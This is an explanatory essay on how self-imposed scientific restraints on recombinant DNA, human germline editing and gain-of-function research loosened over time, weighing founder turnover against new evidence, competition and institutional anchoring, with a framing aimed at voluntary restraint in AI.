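# How scientific taboos weaken after their first advocates leave, and what this means for restraint in AI

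## Research taboos and the three cases

Scientists have sometimes agreed not to do research they could do. In 1974 a committee of American molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied. Researchers and governments have also set limits on changing the DNA of human eggs, sperm and embryos, and on experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Some of these restraints weakened and others held, and the reasons are also relevant to artificial intelligence, where companies have adopted voluntary limits on their own work.

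### Norms, taboos, moratoria and laws

It helps to reserve "taboo" for limits that exist only in researchers' opinions, because these limits, unlike statutes, can disappear without anyone deciding to end them. People often use the word more loosely, for any limit on research.

A *research norm* is a shared expectation among researchers, written or unwritten, about what work they should or should not do. After the gene-editing tool CRISPR arrived in 2012, many organisations published their views on using it to make changes that a child would inherit. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a 2018 review of those statements, found that most opposed such editing for the time being. The statements had no legal force, but they recorded what respected organisations expected of researchers.

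A *taboo* is a research norm so strong that merely proposing the forbidden work brings disapproval. One sign of a taboo is that people who disagree with it keep quiet. In a 2026 news story republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, which follows human genetic technologies, a reporter described scientists who privately favour editing embryos but are mostly "too timid to speak up publicly". The reporter did name one supporter, so the silence may be ending.

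People who propose a restraint can also face disapproval. In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* warning about some of the first recombinant DNA experiments. They never sent it. Pollack and Cobb (2022) recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* that the two men feared retaliation from James Watson, the director of their laboratory. Three years later Watson signed the public request for a halt.

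A *moratorium* is an agreed halt to a kind of research for a set time or until a condition is met. The model is *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in which Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The halt was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. For experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, they proposed only a fairly mild norm, that nobody undertake them lightly.

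A law binds even people who reject the reasoning behind it. *Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act*, a paper arguing for reform of that statute, quotes section 5(1)(f), which forbids heritable changes to the genome of a human cell or embryo.

Many restraints fall between a norm and a law. No bill to control recombinant DNA research passed in the United States in the 1970s, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the work, could withhold money from anyone who ignored its guidelines. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* cites a survey of 39 countries in which 25 banned human genome editing by legislation and four, including China, by guidelines, which are harder to enforce and open to amendment. *Institutional anchoring* is a matter of degree. It means tying a restraint to a law, a funding condition, an office or a procedure that outlasts the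 people who made it.

### The biology

To make recombinant DNA, a biologist uses enzymes that cut DNA at particular points and leave ends that stick to other pieces cut the same way. The biologist can then join a gene, for example from a frog, to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. When the plasmid copies itself, it copies the foreign gene too. Researchers first joined DNA this way in 1972 and put foreign genes into the bacterium *E. coli* a year later, according to Undark's *Matthew Cobb on the Ethics of Genetic Engineering*, an interview with the biologist and historian who wrote with Pollack. *E. coli* was the standard laboratory organism. Berg's committee was worried because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease.

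The consequences of editing a person's genes depend on which cells are changed. Editing body cells, which biologists call somatic cells, affects only the patient. In 2019 doctors altered the blood cells of Victoria Gray, an American with sickle-cell disease, so that they made more of a form of haemoglobin that the disease does not affect. Cobb reported that Gray was still well three years later. This kind of treatment does not change eggs or sperm, so patients can still pass the faulty gene to their children, as KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* (2026) notes. *Germline editing* changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos. A child born from them also has the change in their own eggs or sperm, and can pass it to later generations.

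Many governments treat germline editing in the laboratory separately from its use to start a pregnancy. British regulators have licensed gene editing in embryos for research, on condition that researchers stop within 14 days of development and then destroy the embryos, according to the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy's *The likely future of heritable human genome editing* (2025). A 2020 survey, *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, covered 96 countries with relevant policies. Eleven explicitly permitted the laboratory work, but none explicitly permitted starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and 75 prohibited it, five of them with exceptions.

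*Gain-of-function* is the least settled of these terms. In genetics it means any mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, and the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) notes that such mutations often arise in nature. Most work that fits this definition raises no alarm, and the policy argument is about experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. The best-known examples are two 2011 studies in which researchers altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets.

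Scientists disagree about where dangerous research begins. A regulator can list particular pathogens, which is clear but leaves out anything not on the list. Or it can define the danger by an experiment's result, such as easier transmission, but then researchers have to predict the result to know whether the rules allow the experiment. The United States took the second approach in July 2026, in a policy that covers pathogens in general. The American Society for Microbiology objected to the policy's broad definitions, warning that they would impede work on infectious disease (ASM, 2026). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

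Disagreement over what counts as gain-of-function research has practical consequences. US officials suspended 40 projects in 2025 as possibly dangerous gain-of-function research, and about half concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Critics replied that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. People are arguing about different restraints if some take gain-of-function to mean engineered pandemic flu and others take it to mean any change to a pathogen.

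### Who asked, and where things stand

The *founding generation*, the people who argued for a restraint and set it up, is easy to identify for recombinant DNA because eleven of them signed a letter. Germline editing has no comparable starting point. Martin and Turkmendag (2021), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, trace the American moratorium to a subcommittee that the NIH set up in the 1980s to review gene therapy, which declined to rule out germline work permanently. Treaties and declarations followed in the 1990s. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, a group including the CRISPR pioneer Emmanuelle Charpentier called for a moratorium again, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*.

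The gain-of-function pause had unlikely founders. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reported that its promoters were the chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board and two flu researchers whose own experiments had caused the alarm, Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka. They modelled it partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium, but they always meant to resume the work. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues wrote in *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* that the pause was meant to give them time to explain the benefits of the work and governments time to review their policies.

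| Case | Who asked for restraint | Feared harm | Began | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Eleven US scientists, chaired by Paul Berg | Altered bacteria spreading antibiotic resistance, toxins or cancer-causing genes | July 1974 | Moratorium ended after a 1975 conference; NIH guidelines still apply, with a draft replacement published in August 2026 |
| Germline editing | An NIH gene therapy subcommittee; later, international bodies and groups of scientists | Eugenics; irreversible harm to descendants | 1980s | No country was known to permit it explicitly for pregnancy in 2020; the US drug regulator may not consider trials |
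| Gain-of-function research | Flu researchers and the chair of a US advisory board | Accidental or deliberate release of a more transmissible virus | January 2012 | The 60-day pause is over; the US now bars federal funding for work it classes as dangerous |

The status column shows that the restrictions have changed in different directions. The recombinant DNA rules allow far more than the 1974 letter did. On pathogens, the United States has moved from a voluntary 60-day pause to a funding prohibition, which the White House approved on 20 July 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The legal barriers to germline editing mostly remain, but expert support for them has weakened, and companies have noticed. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports on Origin Genomics, a New York start-up that hopes to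 show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

*Loosening* here means any change that permits more than before, whatever the reason. A single document can loosen some rules and tighten others. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), for example, would extend the old recombinant DNA rules to all biohazards but cut the paperwork for low-risk research.

### Five explanations for loosening

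One hypothesis is that a taboo weakens when its founding generation leaves. The founders know why they wanted the restraint, and their standing makes it risky for a junior colleague to challenge it. Newcomers inherit the rule without having taken part in the argument that produced it. As they replace the founders (*turnover*), fewer people remain who would disapprove of breaking it. If this is right, a restraint should loosen late, perhaps thirty or forty years after it began, as its founders retire, die or give up their committee seats. Newcomers should lead the change, over the objections of any surviving founders.

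The dates cause some trouble for this idea. Berg died in 2023 (Lukiw, 2023, *A tribute to Dr. Paul Berg (1926–2023)*), almost half a century after the letter, and scientists had relaxed the recombinant DNA rules long before then. A defender could fairly answer that founders can lose influence while they are still alive, but would then need to date that loss using evidence other than the loosening of the rules.

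The most obvious alternative explanation is new evidence: people may relax a restraint because they have learned that the danger is smaller than they feared. If so, restraints should loosen soon after the relevant results, whoever is in charge, and only as far as the results justify. They should also tighten when results show that the danger is greater than expected. The National Library of Medicine explains the recombinant DNA case this way, saying that within a few years of the 1976 guidelines, experience had shown that the dangers were minimal.

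Perhaps restraints weaken because people forget the *founding harm*, the real or feared injury that a restraint was meant to prevent. If so, as the last frightening event recedes, restraints should weaken among politicians and the public as much as among scientists, and a new accident should quickly restore them. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function experiments, in the same year that 84 workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were potentially exposed to anthrax. The timing fits, but one coincidence proves little. Recombinant DNA is harder to explain this way, because the founding harm never happened and people could forget only a worry. Berg and colleagues said openly that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

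If weak anchoring is the cause, when a taboo weakens should depend more on institutional schedules than on anyone's age or memory. A pause with an end date should lapse on that date, guidelines should fail sooner than statutes, and restraint should be at risk when a committee closes or a budget clause needs renewal. Pollack and Cobb blame the absence of any overall authority for the return of risky flu experiments soon after the 2012 pause. The American barrier to germline trials is a clause in spending legislation that Congress has to keep passing.

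If competition weakens restraints, a restraint should loosen when a rival laboratory, company or country does the forbidden work or looks about to, even if the founders are still in their posts and the evidence hasn't changed. Peter Marks, then the US official responsible for regulating gene therapies, reasoned this way in Citeline's *Heritable Genetic Modification Debate May Ignite Again As Technology Advances*, saying that if other countries allowed heritable modification, the United States might have to consider whether to keep its ban.

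These explanations can all be true at once, and they are very hard to separate after forty years, when the founders have gone, the original fear has faded, the techniques have improved and there are more competitors. A restraint that loosens after five years is much more informative, because most of the founders are still there and nobody has had time to forget. Tightening is also informative, because a new accident or worrying new data would be a reason to expect it, while turnover gives no particular reason to.

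### Revision and erosion

Loosening a restraint is *revision* if it is justified by evidence that the risk is smaller than people thought, and *erosion* otherwise. Erosion need not be a mistake, since people may be right to value the benefits more or to reject the original moral objection. But a restraint that erodes no longer does what its founders wanted, and the reasons are unrelated to the danger they had in mind.

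The distinction is clear in principle but can be hard to apply. In 2018, the organisers of an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong issued a statement calling the risks of germline editing "too great to permit clinical trials" at that time. They also said that three years of progress suggested it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards such trials. A sympathetic reader could call this the beginning of a revision, because the tools had improved and the experts had started to plan for a day when the risk might be acceptable. A critic could object that the organisers were planning for trials while saying the risk was still too high.

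Martin and Turkmendag give the critic some support. They argue that experts came to accept germline editing partly because the technology improved and partly because of a new emphasis on parents' claims to have a healthy, genetically related child. Those claims may be a good reason to allow editing, but they aren't evidence that it is safe. Experts in 2018 had both reasons available to them, and it is unclear from their published conclusions how far the safety evidence alone would have moved them.

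Waiting for better evidence does not help much with germline editing either. With recombinant DNA, researchers could study altered bacteria in sealed laboratories and find out how dangerous they were. Researchers can learn a good deal about germline editing from animals and from embryos in a dish, but the most direct evidence of its safety would be the health of edited people and their descendants, and nobody can collect that without first creating edited people, which the restraint forbids.

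## How scientists relaxed the recombinant DNA rules they had asked for

American scientists asked for limits on recombinant DNA research in a 1974 letter, and by 1982 they had removed most of those limits. Several of the letter's signers wanted to loosen the limits further and faster than their colleagues did. Historians disagree about whether new evidence or self-interest motivated them.

### From one student's plan to Asilomar

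In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, said during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that she and Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some laboratory animals, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack feared that such bacteria could carry cancer-causing DNA into people, and he told Berg so. Berg was indignant but gave up that part of the plan, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the episode. Mertz was uneasy too, and did not want to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people". That summer Berg also lectured on his work in Sicily, where, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts, about eighty people discussed the hazards over beer until midnight.

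Joining DNA was still slow and difficult, so few people could have done the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, found a much simpler method which, Berg said, "made it possible for anybody to do anything". Scientists began telephoning Berg for materials, and he found that some had not thought about the dangers at all. At a conference that June, biologists voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. The Academy appointed Berg's committee, which wrote the 1974 letter. Besides the moratorium, the committee asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines and called for an international meeting. Watson had suggested the meeting, hoping it would keep the delay short.

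About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, as Katja Grace notes in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety. The remaining concern was accidents, and the participants could not agree on how likely those were. On the last evening, a group of lawyers told them that they might be personally liable for any harm. Berg and the other organisers stayed up late writing a proposal to end the moratorium and resume most experiments, with stricter precautions for those judged more dangerous. Nearly everyone accepted it. Grace names three prominent scientists who voted against it: Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

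Watson and Cohen had both signed the letter seven months before Asilomar. By the time of the meeting, Watson wanted to end the moratorium with or without guidelines, and he later called it "a silly emotional response which we as scientists should all be ashamed of". Nobody had yet tested whether bacteria carrying a virus's DNA could infect an animal, so such a test can't have changed his mind. He complained there that scientists couldn't even measure the risks, and he seems to have concluded that risks they couldn't measure didn't justify a halt. Watson was himself one of the moratorium's first advocates, so his support eroded within months without any turnover.

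Berg's doubts came later and were mostly about politics. In a television interview in March 1977, he said speaking out had been "the right thing to do" at the time, but he would not say whether he would do it again. Distillations reports that he told a senator the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous".

### How the guidelines worked

The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, or RAC, first met the day after Asilomar. It agreed on a draft in December 1975, and the NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976. Until then, the restraint depended largely on scientists keeping their word. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, later wrote that by the spring of 1976, little more than a year after the meeting, the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists" (Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*). He gave this as one reason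 for issuing the guidelines before his staff had finished an environmental review, despite some risk of a lawsuit. The voluntary agreement may not have lasted much longer without NIH funding behind it.

The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier, which Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, described in 1983 (Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*). Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. It had four levels:

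- P1 was ordinary good practice, as in a hospital diagnostic laboratory.
- P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations.
- P3 required air to flow into the laboratory and not out of it.
- P4 confined all work to airtight cabinets, which scientists reached into through glove ports.

Biological containment uses organisms that survive poorly if they escape. Most researchers worked with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the human gut. K-12 with approved plasmids or bacterial viruses counted as EK1. For EK2, researchers had to disable the bacteria further, for example by making them die on contact with bile or depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They also had to show in the laboratory that almost none of the foreign DNA would survive outside special conditions. For EK3, they had to confirm this with tests in animals, including humans or other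 primates.

Each class of experiment needed a particular combination of P and EK levels, so that one barrier would still hold if the other failed. Maxine Singer, a biochemist who had helped to organise Asilomar, summarised the combinations for other scientists in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977). The levels rose with the chance of picking up something harmful. A researcher who cut up all of a plant's DNA and put the unsorted fragments into K-12 needed P2 and EK1. The same experiment needed P3 and EK2 with bird DNA, and either P4 and EK2 or P3 and EK3 with primate DNA, because primate tissue might contain viruses that infect people. A researcher who first purified a single harmless fragment could go down one step on either scale.

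The guidelines also banned using DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, cloning the genes for highly potent toxins such as botulinum, and releasing recombinant organisms into the environment. For all other experiments, applicants for NIH money had to estimate the hazard and say how they would contain it. A committee at their institution certified the facilities, and the NIH's scientific reviewers checked the estimate. If the reviewers and the applicant could not agree, the question went to the RAC or to the NIH office that administered the rules.

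The scientists who had asked for these rules expected to loosen them. Because the hazards could only be guessed at, the guidelines set containment high at first, and the NIH was to change it only when "substantial relevant information" justified the change. Singer adds that the NIH was to review the rules at least once a year.

### Mertz's experiment, from moratorium to exemption

Mertz and Berg abandoned an experiment that would have put DNA from an animal virus into *E. coli* K-12. The guidelines had separate rules for this class of experiment. The table tracks those rules, except in the 1978 and 1980 entries, which describe changes to K-12 work in general.

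| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| July 1974 | The Berg letter asks scientists to defer it |
| June 1976 | Permitted at P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| December 1978 | New guidelines lower containment for most K-12 work |
| January 1980 | Physical containment falls again for some K-12 work; many researchers need notify only their local committee |
| July 1981 | K-12 research exempt from the guidelines, with some exceptions |
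| 2002 | Guidelines merely recommend the lowest level of containment for exempt work |

In 1976 this permission was of little use to most researchers. Singer reported that by January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval. That left only the P4 option, and few P4 laboratories existed. Five years later a researcher could do the same experiment on an ordinary bench without asking the NIH.

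The 1981 exemption covered far more than tumour viruses. About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, according to a Congressional Research Service brief (Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*), so the exemption freed most of the field from the guidelines at once. As NIH worded it in 2002, the exemption did not cover experiments that needed the NIH director's approval. These included making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors need to fight it, which the 1974 letter had also asked scientists to defer.

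### The evidence

The first important evidence came from a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Fredrickson said it was meant to bring together old and new information about the bacteria and the pieces of DNA that carried genes into them. Much of the important information was old. Fredrickson admitted that the molecular biologists who wrote the 1976 guidelines had not consulted enough experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous. To cause disease, a bacterium generally has to survive in the body, establish itself there and do damage, and K-12 is poor at the first two.

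People who were involved described this conclusion differently. Talbot wrote that the Falmouth experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that nobody could turn it into a pathogen by inserting recombinant DNA. Fredrickson made a narrower claim, that K-12 was unlikely to become an *epidemic* pathogen. The difference matters for laboratory safety, because bacteria that couldn't cause an epidemic might still make a technician ill, and laboratory workers might need protection from them even if the public did not.

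The Rowe–Martin experiments tested part of the danger directly. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, put DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, into disabled K-12 and into phage lambda, a virus that infects bacteria. They and their colleagues then gave the products to mice. Very little polyoma is needed to infect a mouse, so this was a good test of whether recombinant microbes could deliver a working animal virus.

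Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, first measured how infectious the viral DNA was without a carrier. Injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice, and mice that swallowed the DNA did not become infected. Chan and colleagues then tested phage lambda carrying polyoma DNA. Phage with a single copy of the viral DNA never infected a mouse, while injected phage with two copies joined end to end could cause infection but was at least ten million times less infectious than the virus. No mouse given the phage by mouth became infected.

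The number of copies matters because polyoma DNA is a ring, which researchers have to cut open to insert. A single copy cannot easily close up again, but a mouse cell can recover a complete ring from two copies in a row. Judging by the two sets of results, even this worst case was at least a hundred times less infectious than polyoma DNA injected on its own, so putting the DNA into the phage had made it safer.

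Two critics, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon, argued in *Nature* in December 1979 that the same results did not demonstrate safety. Polyoma does not normally reach mice inside a bacterial virus, so even a very inefficient infection by that route was new. The experiments also tested only one hazard, the delivery of a virus, and could not show what would happen if gut bacteria acquired a gene for a hormone or a toxin.

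Experience in ordinary laboratories filled some of that gap. Talbot wrote in 1983 that researchers had produced millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories without any demonstrated hazard. The record from the first few years is weak evidence of safety, because researchers worked behind barriers meant to prevent harm. The evidence became much stronger after 1981, when most of the work no longer required those barriers. Biologists had also learned that DNA often moves between different organisms in nature, which Grace points out was unknown at the time of Asilomar. This made recombinant bacteria seem less novel than they had in 1974.

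### Whose interests, and when

People who took part in these events mostly say the rules were relaxed because of the evidence. Talbot concluded that scientists had initially overestimated the hazards. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, go further and call the guidelines four decades of successful self-regulation. They attribute this success to researchers' willingness to pause and to listen to outsiders.

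The historian Susan Wright gave a less flattering account in *Molecular Politics* (1994), which compares American and British policy between 1972 and 1982. She argued that leading biologists narrowed the question at meetings such as Falmouth. They asked whether K-12 could start an epidemic, agreed that it could not, and then let the answer circulate as a general assurance that the research was safe. They had professional reasons, since the rules slowed their work and Congress was threatening to impose worse ones. They also had commercial reasons, which grew as universities and companies saw how valuable the technique could be. The differing descriptions of what the experts had concluded about K-12 support at least the first part of Wright's argument.

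The threat of legislation from Congress was serious. Members introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, by Talbot's count. One, from Representative Richard Ottinger, allowed for prison and fines of up to $50,000, and another, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have given licensing to a commission made up mostly of non-scientists. Scientific societies lobbied hard against them. Two bills, S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, passed their full committees, but neither reached the floor, according to Johnson. Enthusiasm for legislation faded during 1977 and 1978, according to Fredrickson.

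Other federal agencies applied the guidelines to their own grantees, but no federal law required private companies to follow them. Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and bacteria were making human insulin by 1978. Most companies followed the rules voluntarily. The NIH added a formal voluntary compliance scheme in January 1980, and Talbot reported that 51 companies had registered their safety committees by 1983. Companies also asked to grow recombinant bacteria in volumes above 10 litres, which required special approval for certain experiments. The RAC recommended approving proposals to produce insulin, growth hormone and interferon. Companies probably benefited from asking, since the NIH's approval would reassure neighbours and give Congress one less reason to legislate.

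The order of events fits poorly with a simple version of either account. The RAC began to rewrite the guidelines in January 1977, five months before Falmouth. Opponents of the research had sued to stop the Rowe–Martin experiment, and a federal court refused them an injunction only in March 1978. The opinion in *Mack v. Califano* notes that many scientists by then thought the hazards had been greatly exaggerated. The NIH made the first major loosening of the guidelines that December, too early for the Rowe–Martin team's published results to have influenced it. The companion paper on polyoma DNA appeared the following March, and the NIH did not complete its first plan for a wider programme of risk research until September 1979.

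The committee decided that the rules needed changing before it had most of the evidence later cited for changing them. That does not make the decision unreasonable, because infection experts already had the relevant knowledge of K-12 in 1976, and the founders could have learned it at Asilomar if they had invited more of these experts. But the first loosening relied on expert opinion, and the experiments came in time to justify only the later ones.

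Commercial interests are a poor explanation for why the rules began to loosen. In January 1977 Genentech was less than a year old and had nothing to sell, and the guidelines didn't bind companies anyway. The commercial explanation fits better after June 1980, when the Supreme Court ruled five to four that inventors could patent engineered organisms. The K-12 exemption followed a year later, but Johnson records that its immediate prompt was a letter from representatives of the local safety committees, which had to administer the rules.

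Professional interests explain much better why the relaxation began. Fredrickson wrote that the guidelines barely changed for two and a half years while the science "expanded impatiently within", and that researchers particularly resented needing NIH approval for every change to a project in progress. These complaints began almost as soon as the guidelines took effect. Molecular biologists would therefore have had a reason to welcome evidence of safety, and perhaps to examine it less critically than evidence of danger.

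In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the higher-risk recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT. It handed the question to a board of residents, among them a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. None of them knew anything about the subject beforehand, according to Talbot, and none was likely to gain much from the research. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended in January 1977 that it go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additions. The residents, who had no careers at stake, were thus willing to accept the research, but they wanted slightly more protection than the 1976 guidelines required, just as the scientists on the RAC were starting to work towards relaxing them.

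Professional interest also doesn't explain which rules survived. If scientists had cared only about convenience, they would have relaxed all the rules at once. Instead, they started with K-12, the E. coli strain they understood best, and held separate meetings on animal viruses and plant pathogens before changing those rules. They kept special approval for the drug-resistance experiments, where the danger was easy to demonstrate. This suggests that they loosened the rules mostly because they had revised their view of the risks, although impatience probably made them act sooner, and they paid less attention to the risk to laboratory workers than to the risk of an epidemic.

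David Baltimore led the most ambitious attempt to relax the rules further, although he had signed the 1974 letter, set aside his own polio experiments during the pause and helped to organise Asilomar. In April 1981 he and the biologist Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code, with no penalties for ignoring it. Their proposal would also have lowered containment for most experiments but kept the outright bans. A working group of the RAC refused to make the rules voluntary. After several rounds of compromise, the group's chair, Susan Gottesman, offered an alternative that kept the guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH funding and required prior review of certain experiments. The RAC backed her alternative in February 1982 by 17 votes to 3.

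By then the RAC had grown from 14 scientists to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. This committee, full of newcomers, kept the rules compulsory when a founder wanted to make them optional, which is the reverse of what the turnover hypothesis predicts.

### From gene therapy to the 2026 draft

With most laboratory work exempt, the RAC turned to gene therapy, and for years researchers needed NIH approval to put recombinant DNA into patients. In July 1996 the NIH director proposed abolishing the committee and leaving those decisions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to an NIH notice that year. The NIH eventually kept the committee but gave up the power to approve trials. According to NIH (1997), the RAC itself had recommended these changes. In 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died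 in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, and public review of new kinds of trial continued for almost two more decades. The NIH ended the committee's review of gene-therapy protocols in April 2019, saying that it duplicated the FDA's work. Researchers still legally needed the FDA's permission, but the committee no longer discussed the risks to patients in public.

The guidelines may soon be replaced. Since 1976 they have covered research that uses a particular technique, the joining (and later the synthesis) of DNA. The replacement that the NIH proposed in August 2026 would instead cover research that poses a danger to human health, whether or not anyone has altered the organism.

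This change would widen the rules considerably. A comparison table from NIH (2026) shows that the policy would cover toxins, prions and natural microbes that cause human disease for the first time. Institutions would have to give the NIH a written assurance of compliance for approval, which would last four years, and post their incident reports on a public website.

Other parts of the draft would loosen the rules. The rules would no longer cover genetically modified plants or plant pathogens that do not cause human disease. A full institutional committee now has to review all research that needs approval. Under the draft, one or more members could approve several kinds of lower-risk work on its behalf, including work with modified microbes from the safest risk group. Institutions would handle minor accidents without reporting them to the NIH. They could also decide themselves to lower the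 containment level for moderately dangerous organisms, but a first request to do so for the most dangerous ones would still go to the NIH.

Comments on the draft policy closed on 19 October 2026. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026), a February presentation, had scheduled the final policy for that autumn, but NIH does not appear to have published it by early December. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the old guidelines among its current requirements. The draft notice allows six months between publication and the date the new policy takes effect, so the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar are likely to remain in force well into 2027.

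## How expert opinion on human germline editing changed

In 1982 a US presidential commission thought that altering human embryos was too risky to attempt and might amount to eugenics. In 2018 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an influential British body, concluded that it could be morally acceptable, even for purposes other than preventing disease. Between these dates, experts allowed one exception after another and dropped two important conditions, although nobody had shown that an edited embryo would grow into a healthy child.

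### The objections of the 1980s

The commission was created because of a scandal over Martin Cline, an American clinical researcher. In 1980 he used recombinant DNA to try to treat two patients abroad for thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, after his review board at home had refused permission. Martin and Turkmendag treat the commission's report, *Splicing Life*, as the foundation of the American debate for the next twenty years.

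The commissioners thought that editing fertilised eggs was technically uncertain. They thought removing "bad" genes from the population looked like a form of eugenics, and they feared that people might one day call for compulsory genetic treatment. But they rejected the religious objection that scientists would be playing God, and they did not object in principle to altering future generations. They mainly argued that editing was premature, an argument that weakens as the technology improves.

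The NIH subcommittee behind the American moratorium mainly wanted to get somatic gene therapy started, and keeping germline work separate made somatic therapy easier to accept. The first approved trial began in 1990, and the United States had more than 160 trials within six years.

Some of the people closest to the moratorium soon wanted to reconsider it. In 1985 W. French Anderson, the leading scientific advocate of gene therapy, had accepted treating inherited disease but rejected enhancing simple traits such as height or "improving" complex ones. In 1991 LeRoy Walters, who chaired the subcommittee, called for a public discussion of germline treatment, and several pioneers of gene therapy began arguing for a more liberal policy. The founders thus raised the question themselves within a decade, which is not what we would expect if taboos weaken because their founders leave. They made no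 practical progress, because they had little support outside medicine and opponents of embryo research were powerful.

### One exception at a time

Anderson's categories show how a general ban can narrow. "Germline modification" covers laboratory work on embryos that nobody will implant, replacing faulty mitochondria, correcting a fatal mutation and making a child taller. While a single ban covers all of these uses, anyone who defends one use seems to be defending the rest. Once experts consider them separately, they can exempt the one with the most sympathetic patients and the smallest genetic change. Opponents of the next use then have to explain why it is worse than the one already allowed, because altering what a child inherits is no longer a sufficient objection.

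Mitochondrial disease gave patients an ideal case for a first exception to the taboo on heritable genetic changes. Mitochondria supply the cell's energy and carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in those genes can be fatal. In mitochondrial replacement, a doctor moves the nuclear DNA, which holds nearly all of a person's genes, from the mother's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. A daughter born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children, so the change is heritable. The British government argued that this change was insignificant compared with altering nuclear DNA, and in 2015 the United Kingdom became the first country to permit the procedure.

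Supporters of mitochondrial replacement described it as a kind of fertility treatment. Newspapers told the story of Sharon Bernardi, who had lost several children to mitochondrial disease and said everyone had a right to a healthy child. According to Martin and Turkmendag, no such right exists in law. The idea nevertheless outlasted the debate. Opponents in Parliament warned that the technique would lead to wider genetic modification, and they were right that it would set a precedent. In 2017 an American committee on genome editing discussed families who might want editing and then turned immediately to mitochondrial replacement.

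In 2016, a separate American committee had sought a way to allow mitochondrial replacement without making changes that later generations could inherit. It proposed starting with male embryos only, since men do not normally pass on their mitochondria. British regulators saw no need for this precaution, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight children, including girls, had been born through the procedure.

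In a 2021 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the sociologist John Evans tried to explain why some dividing lines last longer than others. He described them as barriers on a slippery slope. A barrier is weak if the cases on either side look alike and the reason for accepting one applies equally to the other. The line between somatic and germline editing was clear and lasted for decades, but Evans argues that it has become too weak to hold and that nothing equally strong has replaced it. Relieving disease, the reason for accepting somatic therapy, turned out to justify some germline editing too.

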